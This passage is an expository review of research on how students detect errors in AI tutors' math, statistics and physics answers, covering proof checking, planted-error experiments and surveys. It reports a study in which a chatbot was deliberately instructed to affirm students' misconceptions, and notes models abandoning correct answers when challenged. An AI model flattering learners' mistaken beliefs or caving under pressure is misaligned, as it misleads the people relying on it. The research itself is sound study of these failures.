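In more advanced mathematics, the answer is often a general statement, which a single counterexample can refute. Suppose the tutor claims that a continuous function on an interval always reaches a maximum. The function f(x) = x on the interval between 0 and 1, excluding the endpoints, is a counterexample because it gets arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches it. A student who knows this example can reject the claim in seconds, but finding one from scratch may take an hour. A failed search is only weak evidence that the claim is true, since the student may have tried the wrong examples.

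The search is hopeless when the statement is true and only its proof is wrong. Take the theorem that every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, endpoints included, is uniformly continuous. Continuity means that at each point x, for any tolerance, there is a distance δ within which the function changes by less than the tolerance. The distance may differ from point to point. Uniform continuity means that one distance works for all points. A tutor might offer this proof:

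1. Fix a tolerance.
2. By continuity, every point x has its own positive distance δ that works.
3. Let the common distance be the smallest of these.
4. That distance works at every point, so the function is uniformly continuous.

The third step fails because there are infinitely many points, and infinitely many positive numbers may have no smallest one. For example, the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on get closer to zero without reaching it. The theorem is true, so the student can't find the gap by testing the theorem on particular functions and has to question the step itself.

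Checking where the proof uses each condition may help. This proof never uses the endpoints, so the same four lines would lead to the false conclusion that 1/x is uniformly continuous between 0 and 1 with 0 left out. For a tolerance of 1, the distance can be at most about 0.009 at x = 0.1 and about 0.0001 at x = 0.01, and it shrinks towards zero as x does. A correct proof uses the endpoints to show that finitely many of the short intervals around the points cover the whole stretch from 0 to 1. A finite list of positive numbers has a smallest member, and the argument then works with slightly smaller intervals.

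Reading proofs this closely is difficult. Osano cites a 2003 study by Selden and Selden in which undergraduates judged purported proofs poorly and often relied on surface features such as format and symbols, which AI tutors usually get right. The student has to find the one unstated assumption the sentence relies on. Once someone writes it out as "any collection of positive numbers has a smallest member", the list of fractions refutes it immediately. A proof assistant could check the steps mechanically, but only after someone translated the proof into its formal language.

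Explaining each step in one's own words, which educational psychologists call self-explanation, can expose unstated assumptions. Osano cites research in which worked examples helped students only when they explained the steps to themselves. That research concerns learning from examples, so it doesn't show how often students catch errors in them. A student can also come up with a convincing explanation for a false step, particularly if the tutor supplied the wording.

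### Computer algebra and textbooks

A computer algebra system, such as Mathematica or the free program SymPy, manipulates formulas by fixed rules. It would catch both errors in the integral above, and it makes far fewer slips than a student. The student still has to interpret the output, because correct answers can look different. For the integral of sin x cos x, the program may return (sin²x)/2 while the tutor gives −(cos²x)/2. Both are right because they differ by a constant, but a student who compares them by eye would wrongly reject the tutor's answer. The student can avoid this mistake by differentiating both answers, which gives sin x cos x each time.

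The program's result also depends on what the student enters. In the pulley problem, a student who types in equations with the tutor's moment of inertia will get 1.40 again, which will look like confirmation. *Grading the Graders* tested a system in which a language model split each problem into parts and SymPy checked them. On 20 problems, the system solved 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while a language model working alone solved all 20 each time. The system did worse mainly because of how the model split up the problems. Students are unlikely to split short exercises as badly, but they face the same risk with any problem stated in words.

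A student can settle the pulley question in about a minute by looking up the moment of inertia of a solid disc in a textbook, which gives MR²/2. Looking things up works best for facts with a name, such as definitions, standard formulas and the conditions of a theorem. It helps little when the tutor has applied a correct formula to the wrong situation, as with the pitch of a moving source of sound, unless the student also reads the text around the formula. Differences in convention can also make a correct answer look wrong. For instance, some textbooks write the first law of thermodynamics as ΔU = Q − W, where W is the work done by the system, and others as ΔU = Q + W, where W is the work done on it.

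Links in the tutor's answer can make checking quicker. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people AI answers to difficult factual questions and found that they relied less on wrong answers when the answers included clickable sources. The study did not test students checking derivations, where a source is less likely to contain the particular step in doubt.

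### Attempting the problem first

A student who has already worked the problem can compare their solution with the tutor's line by line. This takes as much work as solving the problem, and it misses errors when both solutions contain the same misconception. In *VArsity*, an engineering student independently reached the same wrong answer as ChatGPT.

Suárez and González (2026), in *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, tried this order with 20 future physics teachers in a calculus-based electromagnetism course in Montevideo. The students first wrote down what they would look for in a classmate's solution. They then worked in small groups for about 75 minutes on a problem about the electric field of a charged rod, and eight of them solved it fully or in part. Finally, each student asked an AI tool for a solution and read it once. Most used GPT-5.4 mini, and three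 used Gemini 3 Flash.

No student accepted the solution outright. Sixteen leaned towards accepting it but wanted to check something, and four did not accept it. The students who had made progress on the problem looked at signs, units and the logic of the procedure. The other twelve mostly had trouble following the integrals, and one wrote, "Since I do not understand the integration steps, I cannot accept the solution".

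All 20 AI solutions were correct, so the study could not test whether an earlier attempt helps students detect errors. It also had no comparison group that read the solutions without attempting the problems first, and the first exercise may have made the students more critical. One student hesitated because the AI had used a vector approach that the class had not, which shows that an attempt can also lead a learner to doubt a valid alternative.

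Even the twelve who could not follow the integrals could easily check the final formula if they knew the field of a point charge. A charged rod looks like a single point from far enough away, so the formula must approach the point-charge field at large distances. The problem included an instruction to examine this limit, but most problems don't include instructions for the most useful check.

Before reading the tutor's answer, a student can write down a prediction of its sign, its rough size, and which quantities should matter. This takes a minute, which is quicker than attempting the full problem, and it is independent of the tutor's reasoning. After reading a fluent solution, the student may find it hard to say what they would have expected.

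### Asking the AI again

The easiest check is to ask the model the same question again. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students how they identify false AI output. Of the comments that described verification, 70% mentioned checking elsewhere, such as in lecture slides or by running the code, and 30% mentioned going back to the same model. Several students reasoned that if the answer changes each time, the model is guessing.

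That reasoning is sound, but an answer that stays the same can still be wrong, like the wrong answers GPT-5.1 kept repeating on the mechanics test. Such errors also occur in plain arithmetic. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, did much worse on 84 × 2/7 than on most other fraction problems, which it handled well.

People can take an AI's repetition of an answer as confirmation. Before their larger experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to answer three questions with ChatGPT, then answer them again after using follow-up prompts, such as asking for more explanation or challenging the previous answer. Accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and participants became more confident when ChatGPT repeated its answer. One university student interviewed for *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning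 outcomes* (2026) also treated agreement between AI responses as a form of checking.

Where the student asks for a check also matters, because models are worse at finding mistakes in their own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how often models corrected the same kinds of errors in their own output and in text from outside. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, failed to correct roughly 41% of the errors in its own text that it could correct in someone else's.

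A student might avoid this by pasting the solution into a new chat. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them in several ways.

| Review | Planted errors found | Reported problems that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Once, in the same chat | 28% | 26% |
| A second time, in the same chat | 23% | 21% |
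| Once, in a new chat | 27% | 32% |

On a score that combines both columns, a new chat did better than a second review in the same chat, but not clearly better than a single review in the same chat. Every kind of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors, and most of the problems it reported were not among them. Some of those problems may have been real faults, since Song matched reports to errors with an automatic rule. The figures are only a rough guide to what a student would see, because the material contained no mathematics and Song dropped one of the three same-chat runs, whose records could not be verified.

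Students should probably avoid asking an AI tutor "are you sure?", since models can change a correct answer when questioned. It seems more useful to ask for something students can check without the AI, such as the name of the theorem or the value of the formula in a simple case.

### Which checks students use

Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues surveyed about 100 students in a Boston University statics course, near the start and end of the semester, on how they check AI answers (*Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, 2026). The share who described solving the problem again themselves rose from 25% to 30%, and the share who followed the AI's steps fell from 34% to 26%. About one in seven compared the answer with course materials. Over the same months, weekly use of AI for the course rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who described little or no checking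 rose from 5% to 12%. These figures are self-reported, and students may check less than they say.

Solving the problem again takes the most effort of the checks listed here, and many students may not know the easier ones. Lenz, Emigh and Gire (2018), in *Surprise! students don't do special-case analysis when unaware of it*, interviewed 11 students in introductory physics. None of them tested a special case or knew the technique, although homework instructions had suggested it to six of them. Other students rely on impressions. In the survey by Shoufan and Esmaeil, just over half of the comments described noticing that an answer seemed illogical, too general or off topic. Such impressions would not help a student catch a wrong sign or a missing factor of two.

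None of these studies compared groups of students assigned to different checks, so we cannot tell which checks help students find the most errors. The closest measure comes from *Analytic Framework for Students' Use of Mathematics in Upper-Division Physics* (2013), which analysed students' exam solutions in an advanced physics course. Students rarely checked their work unprompted, though they could check units when a question asked them to. Checking units would have helped 10% of 42 students on one part of an exam question and alerted 33% of 40 to a mistake on another. Units checks may well catch a smaller share of the errors in an AI tutor's solutions, because the errors left in a polished derivation are more likely to be slips such as M instead of M/2, which has the same units, than kilograms added to square metres.

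## Experiments with errors planted in a tutor

Even an easy check helps only if the learner thinks to use it, and experiments with planted errors can measure how often learners do. Two such experiments from 2025 seem to conflict. In one, adults studying statistics missed most of a chatbot's errors and did much worse on practice problems. In the other, people whose mathematics feedback contained an error in every message learned more than people who got no feedback.

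### A statistics chatbot programmed to err

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for introductory statistics and put it in an online course similar to those on Coursera. They programmed it to make a specific factual error about the topic the learner was studying. The 177 participants, college students and other adults, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot questions at any time, use an online textbook or search the web. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

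Learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from the institute where Li teaches. When they met errors, they got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right on average, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors. Undetected errors also reduced learners' self-efficacy, their belief in their own ability to do the work.

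In surveys and interviews, some participants said they had checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. A beginner may know too little for a wrong reply to conflict with anything. Suppose a chatbot states that a p-value of 0.03 means there is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis, usually the claim that there is no effect, is true. The p-value is really the chance of getting data at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. A learner new to the term has no reason to object to the chatbot's version, which is also easier to understand. A learner who already holds this common misconception might even object to the correct definition.

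Other participants, especially those new to the topic, assumed that the chatbot knew better and accepted its answers without checking. Li attributes this partly to how eloquent and confident chatbots sound. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) later tested shorter and more hesitant answers in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*. People with either habit never opened the textbook, so it could not help them.

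Participants who trusted the chatbot less correctly reported its errors more often. Distrust may have led them to check more, but catching errors may also have lowered their trust.

People with less experience of chatbots and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors, but the groups whose practice scores fell further were different: people who knew less statistics beforehand, and women. This may be because someone who knows the topic can ignore a wrong reply and solve the problem without reporting the error, while a beginner has nothing else to go on. The larger drop among women has no equally obvious explanation. With 177 participants split into several groups, these comparisons are much less certain than the overall result.

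Li suggests introducing chatbots later in a course, once students have learned the basics and are preparing for a test. This fits the finding about prior knowledge, but the experiment did not vary when learners got the chatbot.

### What the 15% figure leaves out

A report button may miss errors that students notice but excuse. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) observed computer science students with a tutor they believed to be either human or AI, and found that they usually explained away or played down the mistakes they noticed. In one case, a student wrote that a program discarded everything except text, when it discarded the text, and the AI tutor accepted the description. The student realised this on seeing the model answers and remarked that "AI doesn't remember a lot, I guess".

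Suppose that learners who silently noticed the error and recovered from it did as well on the practice problems as the group with an error-free chatbot, which got at least 60%. If more than half of the learners had done so, the average would have been above 30% even if everyone else had got every problem wrong. The actual average was 25% to 30%, so at most half can have noticed the error and recovered, and the true share is probably much lower. More learners may have felt that something was wrong without being able to correct it.

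The 15% figure is also hard to interpret without a false rejection rate, because a bonus for reports gives learners a reason to report correct answers too.

The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning that the researchers did not assign learners to groups entirely at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Learners also chose when to ask the chatbot. Those who were struggling may have asked more often and met more errors, then scored lower both because of the errors and because they were already struggling. Li and colleagues used a statistical method called Bayesian causal inference to try to separate the effect of the errors from other differences between learners. This method can adjust only for differences that the researchers measured. Unmeasured differences would have to be very large to explain a gap of at least 30 percentage points, but they could more easily explain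 the contrasts between men and women or between native and non-native speakers.

### Feedback that was wrong every time

*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger design, a preregistered randomised trial. On an online tutoring platform, 252 learners solved twelve mathematics problems covering three learning objectives. Three groups received feedback written by a large language model, with errors in none, half or all of the messages, and a fourth group received no feedback. The researchers measured learning as the difference between scores on tests taken before and after the practice.

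Learners whose feedback was always right or always wrong improved significantly, and both groups gained significantly more than learners who got no feedback. Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly. Learners whose feedback was always wrong also took longer and were more confused than learners who got no feedback.

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors, spent more time on the feedback and so thought harder about the mathematics. Learners who received more errors rated the feedback as less accurate, which supports the idea that they noticed the errors. The extra time could mean that they were thinking harder or that they were stuck, and the reported confusion fits both. The trial controlled who received errors but not how hard they thought, so it cannot establish that harder thinking produced the gains.

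The wrong feedback may also have taught something directly, because every message contained an error but wasn't necessarily wrong throughout. For example, feedback on 2(x + 3) = 16 might expand the bracket to get 2x + 6 = 16, subtract 6 to get 2x = 10, and then give x = 8. The last step is wrong, but a learner who didn't know how to begin has now seen two correct steps. Anyone who knows that 2x means twice x can also see that 8 doesn't fit. This learner could improve even if the tutor's unreliability didn't prompt deeper thought.

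The lack of a significant gain in the half-wrong group is weak evidence that half-wrong feedback is worse than feedback that is always wrong. The 252 people were split into four groups of about 63, so a true advantage of 0.35 standard deviations over the group without feedback would reach statistical significance only about half the time. Even if all three feedback groups learned equally well, two could easily show a significant gain while the third did not. Showing that the half-wrong and always-wrong groups differed would require comparing them directly.

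The tests add another doubt. Each lesson used the same two questions before and after the practice, and people often do better on a question the second time they see it. The group without feedback also saw the questions twice, so repetition alone cannot explain why other groups gained more. But a better score on a repeated question doesn't show that the learner could solve a new one. Each question also counts for half of a lesson's score, so one lucky guess can change that score a lot.

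The published abstract also contradicts itself on how useful learners found the feedback. According to one sentence, the always-wrong group rated it as more useful than the other two feedback groups did, but according to a later one, ratings of usefulness fell as errors increased. The second version is more likely to be right, because it agrees with the ratings of accuracy and the abstract's argument that learners' impressions are a poor guide to how much they learn depends on it. In that case, learners undervalued feedback that had helped them, whereas the first version would mean that they valued feedback they also recognised as inaccurate.

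A clearer test of the explanation would vary how reliable a tutor is separately from how reliable it seems, for example by giving people correct feedback that they have reason to doubt. *Fallible AI tutoring*, a project under way at Saarland University, varies both a tutor's accuracy and the confidence it expresses to find out whether uncertainty about the AI makes learners monitor its answers and their own learning more closely.

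### Why the two results differ

The two studies differ partly in their comparison groups. Li and colleagues compared a chatbot that made errors with one that did not, while in the mathematics trial, learners who got always-wrong feedback did better than those who got none. Both results could be true, because a flawed explanation can be much worse than a correct one and still better than none. The combination would still be surprising, given the significant gains from always-wrong feedback and how badly Li's learners did.

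The errors in the mathematics feedback were probably easier to see. If learners have an independent 15% chance of noticing each error, they would notice at least one of twelve wrong messages 86% of the time, and could then reasonably distrust the rest. With six wrong messages, the figure is 62%, but these learners then have the harder task of working out which half of the feedback to believe. This might explain why half-wrong feedback helped less, if it really did. The percentages are only an illustration, because the 15% detection rate comes from a different study.

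A learner can check a solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but has to look up the meaning of a p-value. This difference depends more on the kind of statement than on the subject, since mathematics and statistics both include calculations and definitions.

Timing probably also matters. Learners in the mathematics trial received feedback on problems they had already worked on, so they could compare it with their own reasoning. People using the statistics chatbot could ask for an explanation before they had formed a view, then use it to answer the practice problem. Li's practice scores therefore reflect the immediate effect of wrong information, while the mathematics trial measured how much learners had improved by the end. A learner who was misled at first but worked it out later would score poorly on the first measure and well on the second.

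In the statistics study, errors did more harm to people with less prior knowledge. In the mathematics trial, people who knew more were better at recognising wrong feedback as inaccurate, but they did not gain significantly more or less from it than others. The trial could have missed a difference because it used the first test both to measure prior knowledge and as the starting point for the gain, and people who got nearly everything right on that test had little room to improve.

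The benefit of knowing the material is clearer with simple sums. In *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues had 77 British primary school pupils judge answers from a robot that ran on ChatGPT. Most could tell right answers from wrong ones, and those who could answer the question themselves were better at it. This is expected when pupils can check an answer by redoing the sum. The study doesn't show how well university students would catch errors in a topic they are learning for the first time.

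### When the tutor knows less than the student

Knowing more does not always protect a student from an AI tutor's errors. Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, tested master's students in courses on interactive visual data analysis and computer vision at a German university. The students attempted multiple-choice questions twice and were randomly assigned to see GPT-4o's answers and explanations on the first attempt, the second, or neither. The errors were GPT-4o's own, but the researchers knew which questions it had got wrong. The table compares average scores on the first attempt.

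| Course | GPT-4o alone | Students without its answers | Students with its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual data analysis | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Computer vision | 84% | 93% | 86% |

In both courses, students who saw the answers had scores closer to GPT-4o's than those of students who did not. This raised scores where the model did better than the class and lowered them where it did worse. Stamatakis and colleagues suggest that AI answers may hurt students with more prior knowledge, but they did not measure prior knowledge separately. The simpler explanation is that students moved towards the answers of a tutor that was less accurate than they were.

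The computer vision students who answered the questions before seeing GPT-4o's answers were much less affected. Seven of the nine kept the same score and two did worse, and their average fell by about one percentage point. Committing to an answer first may protect students, but the numbers are far too small to be sure. Only nine or ten students in each course saw the answers on the first attempt, and the study's main statistical tests found no significant effect in either course. Only about 30% of the students in the two courses had agreed to take part.

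In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), people solved problems in game theory and Python programming with AI help. In one example, a participant started with the correct answer to a game theory problem but changed it after the AI suggested a wrong one.

### Errors that agree with the learner

Errors that confirm a learner's own mistake are probably the hardest to notice. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), on AI feedback in statistics teaching, cites a 2023 paper by Li and others which found that students have more trouble detecting feedback that calls a wrong answer correct, and that such feedback harms them. The 2023 paper is part of earlier research on automatic marking of short answers. Li (2025) brings that research together with the chatbot research in *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content*.

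In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to improve two programs, one predicting people's income and the other the quality of wine. The researchers had put four faults in each, such as data with ten times as many examples of one category as of the other.

Students got help from two chatbots built on GPT-4.1. Before each reply, a separate language model that had the solutions identified any misconceptions in the student's message and passed them to the chatbot. The researchers instructed one chatbot to support what the student believed, even if it was wrong. The other had no such instruction and tended to correct mistakes. Each student used a different chatbot for each program, and the researchers varied the order and the pairing of chatbots with programs.

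Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeing one. The 5% was not significantly different from zero. Results varied widely between students, but the gap between the two chatbots was significant. When students expressed a misconception to the agreeing chatbot, they ended up acting on bad advice in 47% of the exchanges, compared with 3% for the correcting one. These percentages are less reliable than the program scores because one of the two people who classified the exchanges had designed the chatbots and run the sessions.

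Students could measure each program's performance, so they could have noticed that something was wrong. But 71% said afterwards that they had noticed no difference between the chatbots, and they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. Students may not have blamed the chatbot for disappointing scores, since a program can perform badly for many reasons and they knew they were beginners.

Before and after each task, students took a quiz in which they judged 12 statements about the program true or false and said how confident they were. After using the agreeing chatbot, they did worse on a score that took their confidence into account, but the number of statements they judged correctly did not differ significantly. This suggests that in a session of 10 to 15 minutes, the chatbot may mainly have affected how firmly students held their beliefs.

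The agreeing chatbot was an extreme case, so the gap is probably larger than a student would find between two ordinary tutors. The researchers also encouraged students to ask about their own hypotheses. In pilot sessions, open requests such as "tell me what's wrong with the code" had revealed little about what the student believed, and the two chatbots had behaved much alike. A student who writes down a prediction before consulting a tutor may therefore do better not to mention it when asking the question.

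### How far planted errors resemble real ones

Planting errors avoids a bias in students' own reports, which can include only the errors they noticed. The students surveyed by Shoufan and Esmaeil mostly described invented references and facts, but the researchers caution that this probably reflects how easy those errors are to notice rather than how common they are. Planting errors also lets researchers give different people the same error, or change only one feature of it.

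The results depend on which errors the researchers plant, because real errors vary greatly in how much they matter. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* examined AI feedback on 70 students' mock exams. Many of the errors were single wrong words or bad translations, and others were misleading explanations. The model made these errors even though the instructors had given it the correct answers. A student can often read past a wrong word without harm. Researchers who plant only misleading explanations will find a lower detection rate than they would for the whole mixture, but they will learn more about the errors that do damage.

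Planted errors also tend to be much more frequent than real ones. A tutor that is wrong in half or all of its messages gives learners many chances to become suspicious, but a learner using one of the better tutors might go weeks without meeting a mistake. People in Li's study also had a report button and a bonus to remind them that the chatbot could be wrong, and students at home have neither. The study's 15% reporting rate could therefore be higher than the rate among students at home, even though it leaves out people who noticed an error but didn't report it. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how months of correct answers affect vigilance.

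How researchers present the tutor may also affect whether learners catch its errors. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) gave physics students an AI that acted as a fellow learner instead of an instructor. It concludes that this preserved learning and reduced how accurate the AI needed to be. Learners have more reason to question a peer than an expert, so a detection rate measured with a chatbot presented as an expert might not apply to one presented as a peer.

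Researchers can now plant errors automatically, which makes larger studies possible but can bring back the problem of unequal groups. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children configured their own chatbots and then tested them. When a child's settings were unclear or inconsistent, the system used a language model to make the reply wrong but still fluent, without telling the child, so children who wrote poorer settings met more errors. If they also noticed fewer of them, the cause could be the number of errors, the children's skill or both. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to plant the errors at random.

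## Studies of students judging and using AI solutions

Students had trouble judging mathematical arguments long before AI wrote any, so research on proofs written by people gives a baseline for how much of the difficulty comes from the mathematics rather than the AI.

### Judging proofs written by people

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates who were a few weeks into their first course on proofs. Each student judged four short arguments for the same theorem: if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. Earlier students had written the arguments for a test, and by the researchers' standard only one was a proof. One of the faulty arguments ran roughly like this:

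1. Let n² be a multiple of 3.
2. Then n = 3m for some whole number m.
3. So n² = 9m² = 3(3m²), which is a multiple of 3.

The algebra is correct, but the second line assumes what the argument should prove. The rest proves the converse, that if n is a multiple of 3, then so is n². At first only two of the eight students rejected this argument, and four accepted it. One student still accepted it at the end of the interview and said it was the easiest to understand.

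Eight students each judged three faulty arguments and one genuine proof, which gave 24 chances to catch a fault. On first reading, they caught the fault in 10 cases (42%), accepted the argument in 8 and were unsure in 6. By the end of the hour they had caught 18 (75%), and all eight accepted the genuine proof. In between, the interviewer, who also taught their course, asked questions such as where a symbol had come from, but never revealed whether an argument was right. Selden and Selden credit most of the improvement to the extra reflection these questions prompted. The interviewer also stopped accepting "unsure" as an answer, which accounts for some of the change.

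The students said they read proofs thoroughly, step by step, and several said they would try an example, but few did so in the interviews. Students probably exaggerate in the same way when surveyed about how they check AI answers.

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, compared 18 first-year mathematics students in Britain with 12 research mathematicians. The study used the same four arguments and two more, and recorded where participants looked on the screen. The mathematicians always rejected the three arguments with clear mistakes, but the students accepted them in 28 of 54 cases (52%). Eleven of the 18 students accepted the argument that proves the converse.

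Another of the three arguments, about prime numbers, relied on the claim that any number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. Eight of the 18 students accepted the argument, although testing small numbers would have exposed the false claim in under a minute.

The two groups took about the same time overall, so the students did not miss these mistakes by rushing. Students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, and mathematicians spent 45%. The mathematicians also moved their eyes back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, which suggests that they were working out why each line followed from the one before. Eye movements can't show what a reader is thinking, but this interpretation fits the argument above, where the fault is in the step between two lines and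 not in any formula.

Inglis and Alcock also describe a 2010 study in which successful undergraduates rarely mistook a few examples for a proof but often accepted invalid deductive arguments. These students knew what a proof should look like but had trouble checking one. This is a problem with an AI tutor, because its faulty proofs usually look like deductions.

Two of the Seldens' eight students had proved the theorem themselves at the start of the interview, and they were the only ones to point out that the argument above proved the reverse statement. But one of them misread another argument, apparently because she saw in it a false start from her own attempt. Selden and Selden suggest that students compare an argument's first and last lines with the theorem, which they can do without proving it themselves. A proof of this theorem should start from n² and finish with n. They suspect that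 students could learn this check fairly easily because it takes little understanding of the concepts involved.

Even experts disagree about arguments that skip steps. According to Inglis and Alcock, the eight mathematicians in Weber (2008) all agreed on only two of the Seldens' four arguments. In the British study, five of the 12 mathematicians rejected the one argument that Selden and Selden had counted as a proof, some because of how it was written. A student who objects to a gap in an AI tutor's proof may therefore be applying a stricter standard rather than making a mistake.

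### Judging AI solutions to physics questions

Deutsch and Oca gave a similar task to 38 engineering students at one American university. Their online survey contained four multiple-choice questions on introductory physics, each shown with the option GPT-5.1 had chosen and a short explanation. All the students had taken, or were taking, a course in at least one of the two subjects. Without using AI, they had to say whether each solution was correct and how confident they were.

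| Question | GPT-5.1's solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Mechanics 2 | Right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Right | 26 | 12 |

Students accepted wrong solutions in 6 of 76 cases (7.9%) and rejected right ones in 16 of 76 (21.1%). One sentence in the paper contradicts these counts by stating that students were worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones.

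The detection rate of 92% is far higher than any in the proof studies, probably in large part because of the material. The questions came from standard tests of basic concepts, so a student who had taken the course could pick an option and see whether GPT-5.1 had picked the same one, which isn't possible with a proof or a long derivation. A student who picked the wrong option would then reject a correct solution, which may be why 12 students rejected the last one.

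GPT-5.1 had repeated both wrong answers in most of its attempts, so asking it again would not have helped these students. But with only two wrong solutions, a different pair could have given a quite different rate.

Students' confidence was a poor guide to whether their judgements were correct. Most said they were highly confident whether they were right or wrong, and students were highly confident in several of the six false acceptances.

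### When most rejections are mistaken

Half of the solutions in the survey were wrong, and 70 of the students' 86 rejections (81%) were correct. Most tutors are right far more than half the time. If 5 answers in 100 were wrong and a student judged them as well as the students in the survey did, the student would catch an average of 4.6 of the 5 errors but also reject 20 of the 95 right answers. About one in five of those 24.6 rejections would be correct.

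| Wrong answers in 100 | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Share of rejections deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.1 | 10.5 | 81% |
| 20 | 18.4 | 16.8 | 52% |
| 5 | 4.6 | 20.0 | 19% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 20.8 | 4% |

The student's judgement is still useful, because the answers the student accepts are very reliable. If 5 answers in 100 are wrong, the student accepts about 75, including an average of only 0.4 wrong answers. The risk of believing a wrong answer is therefore about 1 in 190, compared with 1 in 20 for a student who accepts every answer.

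So it makes sense to check a rejected answer properly before concluding that it is wrong. At three minutes each, checking the 25 or so rejected answers would take about 74 minutes, or 16 minutes for each error among them. Checking all 100 would take five hours, or an hour per error. These figures leave out the time for the first judgement, which could be considerable for a long derivation.

The rates would probably shift too. A student who expected one wrong answer in twenty, rather than an unknown number out of four, would be slower to object, and so would reject fewer correct answers but also catch fewer errors.

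### Frequent AI users did worse, but perhaps not by trusting too much

In the same survey, the more often students used AI, the fewer of the four solutions they tended to judge correctly. The rank correlation was −0.364, where 0 means no relation and −1 means that ranking students by AI use exactly reverses their ranking by score. If there were no relation, a correlation at least this strong would appear in about one in 40 such surveys. Students who were more confident that they could spot AI errors also tended to do worse, but that relation was weaker and could easily be due to chance.

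The correlation doesn't show that using AI weakens judgement. Students who find physics hard may use AI more because they need the help, and they would judge solutions less well even if they had never used it. Students early in their degree may also use AI more, and some of the 38 may have studied only one of the two subjects. With so few students, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to just below zero.

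Deutsch and Oca describe the result as lower accuracy at detecting errors, but their score also counted judgements of correct solutions. Of the 22 mistaken judgements in the survey, 16 were rejections of correct solutions. The frequent users may therefore have done worse mainly by doubting GPT-5.1 when it was right. The other six mistakes were too few to show whether these users were also more likely to accept wrong solutions.

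In the statistics experiment by Li and colleagues, people with less experience of chatbots reported fewer errors. The two findings can both be true. People who know from experience that chatbots make things up have an advantage when nobody has mentioned errors. A survey that asks "is this solution correct?" reminds everyone that there may be errors, and what then matters is how much physics they know. Experience with chatbots is also different from using them often for coursework. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), which found undergraduates asking ChatGPT questions to test it, also notes that novice and expert users react very differently when a model goes wrong.

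### The physics studies of 2023

The first studies of physics students with ChatGPT used models that were wrong most of the time. In the Göttingen study by Dahlkemper and colleagues, most students had seen the easiest question as homework a few weeks earlier. Students rated the correct answer to that question about 4.0 out of 5 for scientific accuracy. They rated the three flawed answers about 2.1 on average for accuracy, though 3.6 for language. So on familiar material, students gave wrong answers low accuracy ratings even when they thought the answers were fairly well written.

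These students were not used to relying on AI. About three quarters had never used ChatGPT for physics, and 50 of the 85 who gave an opinion strongly agreed that a chatbot's answers are not always correct. Students who now ask a much better model for help every week may be less wary of its answers.

In *Unreflected Acceptance*, Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023) studied students who had to solve problems as well as judge answers. They gave 39 students, mostly in physics and engineering, half an hour to answer four questions adapted from the Physics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Twenty-seven students could use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), and twelve could use Google. The researchers chose questions that ChatGPT couldn't solve outright but could give useful hints on.

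Students using ChatGPT scored an average of 1.0 out of 12, and those using Google scored 1.8. The difference was statistically significant, but both groups did very poorly, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of the questions. They also recruited the groups separately, and most of the Google group took part online, so the comparison is weak evidence of which tool is better.

The students pasted in a question unchanged in 42% of their ChatGPT prompts, compared with about 4% of their Google searches, and 62% of their final answers came from ChatGPT. In interviews, some admitted that they had handed more of the work to ChatGPT as time ran out.

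Students could also mark each ChatGPT reply as good, neutral or bad. They marked 47% as good, while physicists judged only 22% correct. Krupp and colleagues report a false acceptance rate of 57%. The figures are consistent if this is the share of wrong replies marked good, leaving out those marked neutral. It can't be a share of all answers, as the paper describes it, because students marked only 47% of all answers as good. If neutral marks are counted, students probably accepted around 40% of the wrong replies.

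These students marked 91% of the correct replies as good on the same basis, so they were not accepting everything. But their detection rate was less than half that of the engineering students, even though they rated replies one by one and most of the replies came from a tool that was usually wrong.

### How students question AI during a problem

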